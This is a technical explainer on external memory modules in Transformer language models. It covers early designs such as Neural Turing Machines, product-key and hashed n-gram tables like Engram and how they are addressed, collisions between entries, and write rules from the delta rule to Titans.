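# External read/write memory in Transformers, and how continual updating changes a model's behaviour

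## What is external memory in a Transformer?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. External memory in a Transformer is a store of vectors (lists of numbers), separate from the network's ordinary weights, that the network reads as it computes. The store is still part of the network, so the vectors enter the computation directly, without first being converted to text. Some designs leave the store unchanged after training, while others update it as the model runs, after every token or every few hundred tokens, so that text the model processes now can change what it computes later.

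### The Transformer block

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of Transformer blocks then revises these vectors one block after another. Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Transformer*, write the work of a single block as two steps:

A = LN(X + MH(X, X, X))

H = LN(A + FF(A))

X holds the incoming vectors, MH is attention, FF is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and LN rescales the result to a standard size. Attention and the feed-forward network each add to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. Each token therefore has a running vector that accumulates these additions from layer to layer, and a memory can contribute by adding one more term to the sum.

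Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the block computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of the current token with the key kᵢ of every token it may look at, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values (a scaling constant left out):

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

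This is a soft lookup. Every entry contributes to the answer, and the best matches contribute most, whereas in an ordinary dictionary a key either matches or doesn't.

The feed-forward part has nearly the same form as attention. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes it as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where the rows of K are keys, the rows of V are values, and f is a simple non-linear function that takes the place of attention's exponential weights. Attention computes its keys and values from the current text, while those in the feed-forward part are weights that are set during training and are the same for every text.

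### Weights, context and a separate memory

An ordinary Transformer already has two places for information. One is its weights, which hold what the model learned in training. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights stay fixed after training. Training them further risks damaging what they already hold.

The second place is the context, the text the model is processing. To avoid computing the same keys and values again for each new token, the system stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and the model reads all of it to process each new one, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text and the total work grows with the square of the length. Once the cache no longer fits in the hardware's memory, the system has to drop or compress old entries. The system discards the cache when inference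 ends, and *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) contrasts this with the feed-forward weights, which persist.

A separate memory is a third place to store information, and the simplest version is a single matrix S. To store a value v under a key k, the system adds their outer product, S ← S + v kᵀ. To read, it multiplies S by a key. If the stored keys all have length one and are at right angles to one another, the product Sk returns exactly the value stored under k. If the keys overlap, the result also includes other values, each in proportion to the overlap of its key with k. This is the basic case of interference, the damage that one stored item does to another because they share rows or directions. One way to limit it is the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. In exchange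 for this interference, the matrix stays the same size however many values it stores. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the growing cache of ordinary attention with "linear attention", a family of designs that compress all past associations into such a fixed-size state.

Some separate memories are read-only. *TF-Engram* (2026) builds a large table offline from collections of text, keeps most of it on disk, and adds the entries it looks up to the internal vectors of a frozen backbone (the trained network apart from its memory, with weights that no longer change). Reading the table does not change it. A table that a model learned in training is also read-only until something writes to it after training.

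Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, comes with a table that it addresses by hashing the last two or three tokens of the text. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) leaves this pretrained table, T⁰, unchanged and adds a writer, a small trained network that records changes in a separate patch, Δ. The model then reads T⁰ + Δ, and clearing Δ restores the original model. The same table is therefore read-only in the model as shipped but readable and writable in Wu's version, because only the procedure around it differs.

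The memory can also be a neural network instead of a table. *Titan-Llama* (2026) attaches a small one to a pretrained model and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The model processes text in chunks. During each chunk, it reads the memory state left by earlier chunks and adds the result to the output of attention. After finishing the chunk, it uses the chunk's keys and values to update the memory network.

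Huang and colleagues give a notation that covers all of these. Let θ stand for the backbone, φ for the memory state (everything the memory holds at a given moment) and zₜ for what the system observes at step t. Then

φₜ = 𝒜(φₜ₋₁, zₜ)

where 𝒜 is the rule for writing, and the model draws its next token from a distribution that depends on both θ and φₜ. Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore answer the same prompt differently, if they have read different things beforehand.

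### Early designs, 2014 to 2022

The idea is older than the Transformer. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a "controller" network to a matrix M with N rows. At each step the controller puts out a weight w(i) for every row. A read returns the weighted sum Σ w(i)M(i). A write erases first and then adds,

M(i) ← M(i)[1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a

with an erase vector e, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The controller can choose rows by content, comparing a key with what each row holds, or by location, moving on from one row to its neighbour. Graves and colleagues called these operations "blurry", since each of them touches every row to some degree. The blur had a purpose. A smooth operation has a gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change each number to reduce the error, so training could teach the controller how to use its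 memory along with what to answer. From examples alone the machine learned to copy, to sort and to recall associated items.

Its successor, described in *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), could also allocate unused rows, free rows it no longer needed, and follow links recording the order of its writes. After training on random graphs, it answered route questions about the London Underground. Given only the parent, child and sibling relations in a family tree, it could name a person's maternal great-uncle.

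Neither design spread far beyond such tasks, in large part because training took so much time and storage. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) explains that if every operation touches every row, the time for a training step grows with the number of rows. Worse, training has to run backwards through the whole sequence to work out how each write contributed to later errors, and a straightforward implementation keeps a copy of the entire memory for each step. Over 100 steps, this took about 30 MiB for a memory of 64 rows and more than 29 GiB for one of 64,000 rows. The paper's method reads and writes only a handful of rows at a time and logs the changes, so that the backward pass can undo them one by one. This reduced the 29 GiB to 7.8 MiB.

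Neural Turing Machines were also unstable to train. Graves and colleagues had released no code, and *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) found seven open-source versions, some of which failed during training when their gradients became NaN (not a number), while others learned slowly. Results depended heavily on what the memory contained before the first write. On the copying task, networks whose memory started with a tiny constant in every position succeeded about 3.5 times faster than those that had to learn the starting contents. Networks with random starting contents, which five of the seven versions used, did not solve the task in the time allowed.

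Burtsev and colleagues added memory to the Transformer by placing 10 or 20 extra vectors, called "memory tokens", in front of the input. The model reads and writes them with ordinary attention, so it needs almost no new components. On German-to-English translation, 20 memory tokens raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 24.65 to 25.58. The gain was modest, but the trained model depended on the tokens, and its score fell to 3.87 without them. Giving a model more memory tokens than it was trained with also hurt performance. A model trained with 10 scored 7.87 when given 30, compared with 11.75 when given none.

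That memory lasted for one input. *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) reached much further back by saving the keys and values of up to 262,000 tokens from long documents. In one block near the top of the stack, an approximate search retrieves the 32 stored keys closest to each query, and a learned gate mixes the result with ordinary attention. The memory could grow so large because the saved entries are treated as constants, with no gradient passing through them. However, entries become stale during training because the weights change while old entries still reflect the weights that produced them. The system empties the memory at the start of each document.

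They reported their results as perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Most later work uses NLL directly. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. NLL is measured in nats, and lower is better. For a model that otherwise saw 512 tokens at a time, a memory of 8,192 tokens cut perplexity on long web pages from 17.20 to 14.42, a fall in NLL of about 0.18 nats per token.

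Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, returned to memory tokens. Their model processes a long text in segments, and the memory tokens at the end of one segment become the starting memory of the next. When they split a copying task of 360 tokens into more and more segments, the model still solved it perfectly, whereas Transformer-XL, an earlier design that reuses cached vectors from previous text, fell to the level of a model with no memory. The gradient can flow back through the memory, but in their experiments it passed through at most four earlier segments, because each further segment takes up a great deal of GPU memory. The problem that Rae and colleagues described remained. Wu and colleagues avoided it by saving everything, so their model didn't have to learn what to write. Bulatov and colleagues wanted a small memory that selects what to keep, and training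 it to do so required passing the gradient back across segments.

### Three axes

It helps to describe any such design by what holds the content, when the system writes it, and how long it lasts. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme of representation, update dynamics and persistence. The names of memory types are less helpful because papers use them differently. For instance, *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts the key-value cache as "parametric" memory, while Huang and colleagues exclude an unmodified cache from their "in-parameter" memory because it is only a by-product of reading the prompt. The table below also includes MemT-1.0, which Wu regards as the closest relative of Delta N-gram. MemT-1.0 adds new memory blocks to a frozen backbone and keeps a separate state for each user.

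| Design | What holds the content | When the system writes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key-value cache | Cached tokens | Every token | One inference session |
| Linear attention | Fixed-size matrix | Every token | One sequence |
| Neural Turing Machine, Graves and colleagues | Slot table | Every step | One sequence |
| Memorizing Transformers, Wu and colleagues | Cached tokens | Every 512-token segment | One document |
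| Recurrent Memory Transformer, Bulatov and colleagues | A few memory tokens | Every segment | One long text |
| *TF-Engram* | Lookup table | Before deployment | Indefinitely, unchanged |
| MemT-1.0 | Matrices in added blocks | Every token, committed each turn | Indefinitely |
| Delta N-gram, Wu | Patch on a hashed table | Every block of text | Until someone clears it |

The last two columns could vary independently, but Huang and colleagues find that they usually go together. Memories written during use almost always last for one request or one session, while memories that persist almost always date from before deployment. Their comparison is qualitative because the underlying papers seldom share a benchmark. The exceptions, such as the last two rows, are recent, and they are the designs where it matters most how the hundredth or ten-thousandth write affects everything that came before.

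### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity trade-off

When a neural network trains on one task after another, its performance on the earlier tasks can fall sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still lists it as a persistent challenge. McCloskey and Cohen documented the effect in 1989. They taught a small network the seventeen single-digit sums that contain a 1, then sums that contain a 2. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. The same weights encoded both sets, so any change that suited the second also disturbed the first.

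Stability is the ability to keep what has been learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. A plain lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it cannot generalise to a case it has never stored. A network shares its weights among many cases, which lets it generalise but also makes it forget. A memory table inside a Transformer is meant to provide some of the table's stability and some of the network's ability to generalise, by keeping the shared weights frozen and changing only a few rows with each write. This may not work, since unrelated texts may use the same row.

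*Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) notes that models may still contain much of the knowledge that published results count as forgotten, but no longer reach it from the test prompt. A test score alone does not show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible.

A common alternative to writing to a memory is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead of W. If W is square with 4,096 rows and the LoRA rank is 16, B and A contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An operator can remove BA later. Until then, BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, and each further training step can change all of it, whereas a row in a hashed table affects only texts that lead to that row.

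### Memory inside the block and text outside it

Most deployed systems that "remember" instead keep notes, documents or past conversations as text in a database, select some passages when a question comes in, and paste them into the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation is the best-known form of this. It changes the network's input but not the network itself. Every pasted passage takes up room in the context, and the model must process it again each time it is pasted in.

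Huang and colleagues still prefer text to vectors where a task needs exact quotation, a record of a statement's source, deletion of a particular item, or correction by a person. Han and colleagues likewise rate memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues, however, that keeping the memory as text only moves the trade-off between stability and plasticity to retrieval and prompt construction. A system that saves new notes freely learns fast, but it also accumulates duplicates and contradictions, and an outdated note can then reach the prompt in place of the valid one. A person can still find that note in the database and delete it, which is impossible for a value that a long series of writes has blended into a matrix.

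## How does a Transformer find and read entries in a large memory table?

A memory table can have hundreds of millions of rows, but there is time to read only a few dozen of them for each token. A block therefore needs an addressing rule that finds those rows without going through all the others. Most large tables use either learned keys or hashing. With learned keys, the block computes a query from the token's running vector and selects the rows whose keys match it best. Hashing uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens into row numbers, without a search.

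### Learned keys

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) replaced the feed-forward part of some Transformer blocks with a table of keys and values. Reading the table works like attention, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training. The lookup also uses only the k rows whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

The weighted sum takes little compute because k is small, typically 32. Finding I takes much more, because an ordinary search of a table with a million rows compares the query with a million keys for every token.

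Product keys avoid most of this work by building each key from two halves. For a million rows, the layer stores two sets of 1,000 half-keys. Every pairing of a half-key from one set with a half-key from the other is the key of one row, and the layer never has to write out the million full keys. A lookup then goes as follows:

1. Split the query into two halves, q₁ and q₂.
2. Compare q₁ with the 1,000 half-keys in one set and q₂ with the 1,000 in the other, which makes 2,000 comparisons.
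3. Keep the best 32 half-keys from each set.
4. Form all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. The score of a pair is the sum of its two half-scores, so this step needs only additions.
5. Take the 32 pairs with the highest sums and read the values in those rows.

*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the rows as cells of a square grid. Counting from zero, half-keys i and j select row n × i + j, where n is the number of half-keys in each set. If n is 1,000, half-keys 417 and 86 select row 417,086.

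The search skips nearly all the rows but cannot miss any of the true top 32. If half-key i is not among the best 32 in its set, then at least 32 other half-keys in that set score higher than i. Pairing each of them with the same half-key j gives at least 32 rows that score higher than (i, j), because the j part of the score doesn't change. The row (i, j) therefore can't be in the top 32. The same argument works for j, and only exact ties need a separate rule.

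Lample and colleagues measured the speedup from product keys on a six-layer model. With about a million rows in the table, the model processed 35,700 words per second using product keys and 1,200 using ordinary keys. Enlarging the table from 16,000 rows to a million barely changed the speed with product keys, because the time depends mainly on how many values the layer reads. Their layer read up to 128 rows per token across four heads, which had separate queries and half-keys but shared the same values.

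A large table is of little use if the queries keep selecting the same rows. In the million-row table, the test text reached only 25.8% of the rows without batch normalization, which rescales the components of the queries to a similar spread. Adding it raised usage to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0, compared with 23.0 for a model with no memory. In larger experiments, a 12-layer model with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6 and ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer model of the same width without memory, which reached 16.0.

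### *Memory Layers at Scale*

Five years later, *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) scaled product keys to 64 million rows, or 128 billion parameters. In the best design, three blocks read from one shared table. The researchers attached this table to a model with 1.3 billion other parameters and trained the two together on a trillion tokens. The model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 32.6 to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which took about ten times as much computation to train, scored 64.0.

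They also compared the memory with a mixture of experts, the usual way to add parameters without adding much computation. A mixture of experts has many feed-forward networks ("experts") in each block and runs only a few of them for each token. At the 1.3-billion size, with roughly equal total parameters, the memory model scored 42.9 on TriviaQA and the mixture of experts scored 31.5.

With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the gains were smaller and shrank as training went on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the memory added 8.8 points after 200 billion training tokens but 3.4 after a trillion. On MBPP, a programming test, the memory model did slightly worse than the plain one. Memory also could not replace all the feed-forward networks. In a smaller model, three memory layers worked better than one, but six worked no better than one because each memory layer replaced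 a feed-forward network.

Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates would eventually reduce forgetting and allow continual learning, but tested neither. They also warned that memory layers still needed substantial engineering before large-scale production use. The three released models with large tables described below, all from 2026, use hashing instead.

### Hashed tokens

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, a hashed memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University, in January 2026. For each token, the module does the following:

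1. It replaces the token's id with a simplified one. Tokenizers give separate ids to variants such as "Apple" and "apple", and a fixed list merges them. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 ids by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, up to and including the current one. Such short sequences are known as n-grams.
3. It hashes each n-gram with eight different functions, called heads, each of which has its own table. A head multiplies the ids by fixed constants, combines the products bit by bit, and uses the remainder after division by the table's size as the row number.
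4. It joins the 16 rows end to end into a single vector, eₜ.
5. It multiplies the content of eₜ by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's running vector.
6. It adds the result to the running vector, just before the block's attention.

The gate works like a one-entry version of attention. The running vector hₜ acts as the query, and the module computes a key and a value from the rows it has just read:

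kₜ = W_K eₜ, vₜ = W_V eₜ

αₜ = σ( N(hₜ)·N(kₜ) / √d )

hₜ ← hₜ + αₜ vₜ

Here W_K and W_V are learned matrices, N rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the vector's length, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The original also passes the gated values through a small convolution, which mixes in a few earlier positions. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so "the bank" selects the same rows in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Only the gate depends on the rest of the text, and it can only turn the content up or down.

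In its basic form, product-key memory can't weaken its output when no key fits well, because the weights on the values it retrieves always add up to one. Berges and colleagues partly made up for this by multiplying each component of the output by a factor computed from the input.

### How the gate behaves

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, recorded the gates of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram tables. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Function words occur constantly and the backbone can process them with little input from the table, but the table holds much of the model's information about an obscure novel. Across 4,000 such questions, 32% of the two-token lookups in the lower of the model's two tables went to rows that had come up more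 than 1,000 times in a sample of ordinary text. Those rows accounted for only 3.8% of the importance of all two-token lookups in that table, where importance is an estimate of how strongly an error in a row affects the output.

The gate for a single row also varies a great deal from sentence to sentence. The model has four parallel running vectors, each with its own gate, and Chen and colleagues added up the squares of the four gates. For one row that the model reads at "a good", this sum was 57 times larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". Changing that row would therefore matter in some sentences containing "a good" and hardly at all in others.

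Damage to the rows can also go undetected on an ordinary test. When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, accuracy on TriviaQA stayed level. On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and works, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. The gates barely changed, so the loss came from the content. A larger change to the rows might well affect the gates too, because the module computes both the key and the value from them.

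### Collisions

There are far more possible n-grams than rows. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 simplified token ids, which can form about 9.8 billion different pairs, while each head's table has about 16 million rows, or roughly one row for every 600 pairs. With three or four tokens, the ratio of sequences to rows is far higher. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, but many do, and any two that map to the same row share its content. During training, each sequence updates that row differently.

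Using several heads makes shared rows much less harmful. Suppose that the number of pairs in use equals the number of rows in each table and that the hash functions behave like independent random choices. A given pair then has about a 63% chance of sharing its row with another pair in any one head. The chance that this happens in all eight heads is 0.63⁸, or about 2.5%, so nearly every pair has at least one row to itself. Because the module joins the rows instead of averaging them, a shared row affects only its own part of eₜ. The gate scales the whole joined vector by one number, so it can't suppress one bad row and keep the other fifteen.

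Collisions may not hurt performance much in practice. Chen and colleagues report that giving the most frequent n-grams their own rows, in a design called Engram-Nine, did not improve loss at an equal number of parameters, though their model was small and trained on only 82 million tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) likewise reports no consistent gain from dividing up the rows by frequency. In both cases, the model learned the table together with its other weights, so the backbone could adapt to shared rows during training. The results therefore provide little evidence about writes made after training, when a new value can change a row that another n-gram already uses.

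### Does a table help at equal cost?

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens of text, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. One was an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 selectable experts per block. The other had 55 and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. The Engram model scored higher on MMLU (60.4 against 57.4), the reasoning benchmark BBH (55.9 against 50.9) and the programming test HumanEval (40.8 against 37.8). After further training on long texts, it found 97.0% of the items in a test that hides several facts in a long document, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary model.

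The gains on plain factual recall were smaller, at 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which is surprising for a memory. The proposed explanation is that an ordinary model uses its early layers to recognise fixed phrases. To work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, it has to combine the words step by step over several layers. The table supplies the combination at once, leaving the later layers free for other work. Some evidence for this is that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without the table.

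In smaller models, loss was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token and the experts received the rest. Giving the table much more made the model worse because too few experts remained.

The Qwen Team ran a similar comparison with less encouraging results. Loss was again lowest with a moderate table, at 25% of the parameters, but scores on other tests were not clearly better than those of a model with only experts. On MMLU, the version with the lowest loss scored 67.7 and the version without a table scored 68.3. The Qwen models were trained for much longer, on 300 tokens per active parameter, while the 27-billion-parameter Engram comparison works out at about 69. If tables mainly help a model learn facts sooner, as the shrinking gains in *Memory Layers at Scale* suggest, longer training would shrink their advantage. Neither group tested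 this, and their models also differ in other ways.

Tables seem to work better when they are added to the experts than when they replace some of them. In the Qwen experiments, adding a table with 50 times as many entries as the model's vocabulary lowered loss from 1.585 to 1.541 and raised the average benchmark score from 45.4 to 47.9. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but most scores levelled off, and the largest table did worse than the smallest on the mathematics test MATH. The argument for adding a table is that its extra parameters require almost no computation.

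### Hashed tables in released models

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters and another 196 billion in two Engram modules. The model hashes the last two, three and four tokens, with eight heads for each length. The developers left out the convolution because its benefit did not justify the added complexity. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a backbone of 125 billion parameters and a single table layer of 51 billion, stored in the host computer's main memory. It hashes the original token ids rather than merged ones. Cheng and colleagues had found merging ids to be one of the three most useful parts of Engram, but the Qwen Team saw no consistent gain from it.

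In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested these two models and a third, LongCat-Flash-Lite, with and without their memory tables. They removed a table by making every lookup return zero. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic problems.

| Model | Table parameters | Rows | Rows read per token | PopQA, with and without table | GSM8K, with and without table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
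| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196.6 billion | 768 million | 48 | 44.2, 20.9 | 96.4, 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51.2 billion | 320 million | 16 | 36.3, 26.6 | 87.6, 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 123 million | 12 | 26.6, 11.8 | 90.8, 13.0 |

Without its table, the DeepSeek model loses half its score on obscure facts and almost none of its arithmetic, so the table and the rest of the model have fairly separate roles. LongCat-Flash-Lite stops working properly when its table is removed. A model that has always had a table has never learned to work with zeros in its place. Cheng and colleagues gave the same warning about their own removal test, in which the TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original value while one reading-comprehension score stayed at 93%. A drop after removal therefore reflects both the loss of stored facts and the disruption caused by a missing input.

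### Where in the network the table goes

The best layer for the memory depends on how the table is addressed. Learned keys need a query that already reflects the meaning of the text, and little of that meaning is available in the first block. In the six-layer model of Lample and colleagues, a memory in the first layer gave the worst perplexity, 21.5, and one in the fifth gave the best, 19.8. A memory in the last layer did slightly worse than one in the fifth, probably because too little of the network remained to process the memory's output.

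A hashed table can sit in a much earlier layer, because only its gate uses the running vector. Cheng and colleagues moved one Engram module through a 12-layer model and got the lowest loss at layer 2, where one round of attention had already given the gate some context. At deeper layers, the module came too late to save the early blocks any work. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 was very slightly better. The Qwen Team, however, found equal losses at layers 1, 2 and 25, and chose layer 2 partly for speed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has its modules in blocks 2 and 15, which also spreads the tables evenly over the machines during training.

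### What limits speed

Reading a table takes hardly any arithmetic, so the time goes into moving rows from memory to the processor. Berges and colleagues found that the standard software for this step moved less than 400 gigabytes per second, though their GPU could move 3,350. Their rewritten version reached about 3,000.

With learned keys, the system can't select rows until the computation reaches the block, because the query comes from the running vector. The rows are then needed immediately, which favours keeping the whole table in the GPU's own fast memory. With hashing, the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can prefetch the rows, meaning it starts fetching them while earlier blocks are still running. For a prompt, all the row numbers are available from the start. When the model generates text, the row numbers for each new token are available as soon as the model chooses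 it, and the system has until block 1 finishes to fetch the rows for a table in block 2.

Prefetching makes it practical to keep the table in slow storage. Han, Jung and colleagues timed lookups for 4,096 tokens in a compressed version of the DeepSeek tables. The lookups took 0.19 milliseconds from GPU memory and 6.54 milliseconds from the host's main memory, about 34 times as long. Yet when Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in host memory and prefetched from it, an 8-billion-parameter model lost only 2.8% of its speed. Each token also needs little data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 48 rows of 256 one-byte numbers per token, around 12 kilobytes out of 203 gigabytes.

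Keeping the tables on the GPUs leaves less room for the key-value cache. On a machine with eight GPUs, Chen and colleagues found that the DeepSeek tables took up 23.6 GiB on each GPU, leaving room for a cache only a ninth as large as when the tables were in host memory. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving the tables to a shared memory pool, which suits them because they need a lot of storage but little computation.

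### Isolating entries or matching by meaning

For a memory that changes in use, as in Wu's Delta N-gram, the main advantage of hashing is that anyone can work out which texts a change will affect. The row numbers don't depend on the weights, so they stay the same however much the rest of the model changes. Given a list of n-grams from a collection of text, a short program can find every one that maps to an altered row. If a text contains none of these n-grams, the model never reads an altered row and its output is exactly the same as before.

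The drawback is that a row helps only when the same tokens come up again. The model can't retrieve something stored under the last words of "Princess of Wales" when the text says "Diana". A paraphrase or a translation generally leads to different rows, and a misspelling may too. Once the model has retrieved a row, it can generalise from it, since the later blocks process the added vector like any other.

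Learned keys remove this restriction. Two sentences that put the same idea in different words can produce similar queries and so read many of the same rows. Sentences with different meanings can also do this if their internal vectors in the model are similar, and a change meant for one then affects the other. Finding out which texts are affected requires running the model on them. Updates can also change which rows a text reads. In the million-row example, each half-key belongs to 1,000 different rows, so adjusting one half-key changes the keys of all 1,000. Freezing the keys prevents that, but any change in the blocks below still alters the queries and can make a familiar text read different rows.

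Some designs try to combine the two. Lngram, by Chen and colleagues, turns the running vector into a discrete code that serves as an address. It did better than Engram with the same number of parameters, though the largest model in this group of designs had only 8 billion parameters. Because the code comes from the running vector, the system can't fetch anything until that vector is ready. Again, which texts trigger a read of a given row depends on what the network has learned.

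## How is new information written while the model runs?

The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stay fixed after training. A memory that changes while the model runs needs a write rule, which uses the current token's key and value to update the memory state. Most current rules refine the simplest one, which adds the outer product of the key and value to a matrix.

### Adding and correcting

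Take a matrix S with two rows and two columns, all zeros at first, and a key k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. A text first gives the value (10, 0) for this key and later revises it to (0, 10), as when a meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday. The additive rule is

S ← S + v kᵀ

and the delta rule is

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. With β = 1, the two rules give:

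| After writing | Additive rule, rows of S | Reading Sk | Delta rule, rows of S | Reading Sk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (6, 8), (0, 0) | (10, 0) | (6, 8), (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (0, 10) | (6, 8), (6, 8) | (10, 10) | (0, 0), (6, 8) | (0, 10) |

The first write is the same under both rules because the memory is empty. At the second write, the additive rule adds the new value to the old one, so the memory returns their sum, which doesn't show which value came later. The delta rule first reads the old value, (10, 0), and adds only the difference between it and the new value, (−10, 10). This leaves only the new value in memory. With β = 0.5, the memory would return (5, 5), halfway between the old and new values.

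The correction is exact only for the key being written. Suppose the model next stores (5, 0) under a second key, (1, 0), which overlaps with the first. The delta rule stores the new item correctly, but reading with the first key now returns (3, 6.4) instead of (0, 10). Starting from the same matrix, the additive rule would have returned (3, 10) for the first key and (5, 6) for the second. The delta rule therefore keeps the newest item accurate, partly by making older items with overlapping keys less accurate.

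It also can't remove a value until a new one arrives under a similar key. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used form of linear attention, adds a forget gate α, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix before each write. In the notation above, the rule that Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, give for it is

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The layer computes both α and β from the current token. Training can therefore teach it to write strongly at a name or a number and weakly at a comma, or to clear much of the matrix when the subject changes.

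### Writing as training

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. If the loss is half the squared error of a reading, ½‖Sk − v‖², then its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and a step of size β against that gradient is exactly the delta rule. So each write is a small training step on one example, with the key as input and the value as the correct answer.

If writing to memory is a form of training, the memory can be any small network M that can learn to map keys to values, not just a matrix. A network with several layers can represent relations that a matrix can't. This approach is called test-time training, after work by Yu Sun and others, because the network keeps learning while the model is in use.

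Training then happens at two levels. In the inner loop, the memory network changes as the model reads a text. This requires no labels because the text supplies both keys and values. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole model before release. It sets the matrices that produce keys and values, and the gates that control the inner loop, so that what the memory stores helps predict later tokens.

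### Surprise and momentum in Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built the best-known memory of this kind at Google Research. The inner loss for a token is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

They call the gradient of this loss "surprise". If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and the token adds nothing new. The further off the memory's answer is, the larger the change. The full update is

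Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

Here θ is the step size, 1 − α acts as the forget gate, and η controls how much of the previous update carries over to the current token (momentum). All three depend on the token. The model reads the memory by passing a query through M without changing M.

Behrouz and colleagues introduced momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory fails to store what follows. People tend to remember both a startling event and the minutes after it. Momentum works slightly differently, because it repeats the change that the surprising token caused, while each later token still contributes only its own gradient. If η were fixed at 0.5, the surprising token's contribution would eventually double, but the next sentence would get no extra weight. The later tokens can influence how long the repetition continues, because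 η depends on them.

Removing momentum raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 87.1%. Replacing the multi-layer memory with a matrix raised perplexity to 28.5 and lowered long-text accuracy to 85.3%. On one test of finding a single item in 16,000 tokens of filler, the memory network alone scored 80.6% and a version combined with attention scored 95.2%. An earlier test-time training model and DeltaNet both scored zero. The models trained for these comparisons were small, with at most 760 million parameters.

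### Does Titans write only when it is surprised?

In the equations Behrouz and colleagues give for Titans, surprise is the gradient of a squared error, and it scales the write continuously. The step size θ can come close to zero, but no threshold switches writing off. Omidi and colleagues instead describe Titans as writing only when surprise exceeds a threshold based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence does not appear in the equations either.

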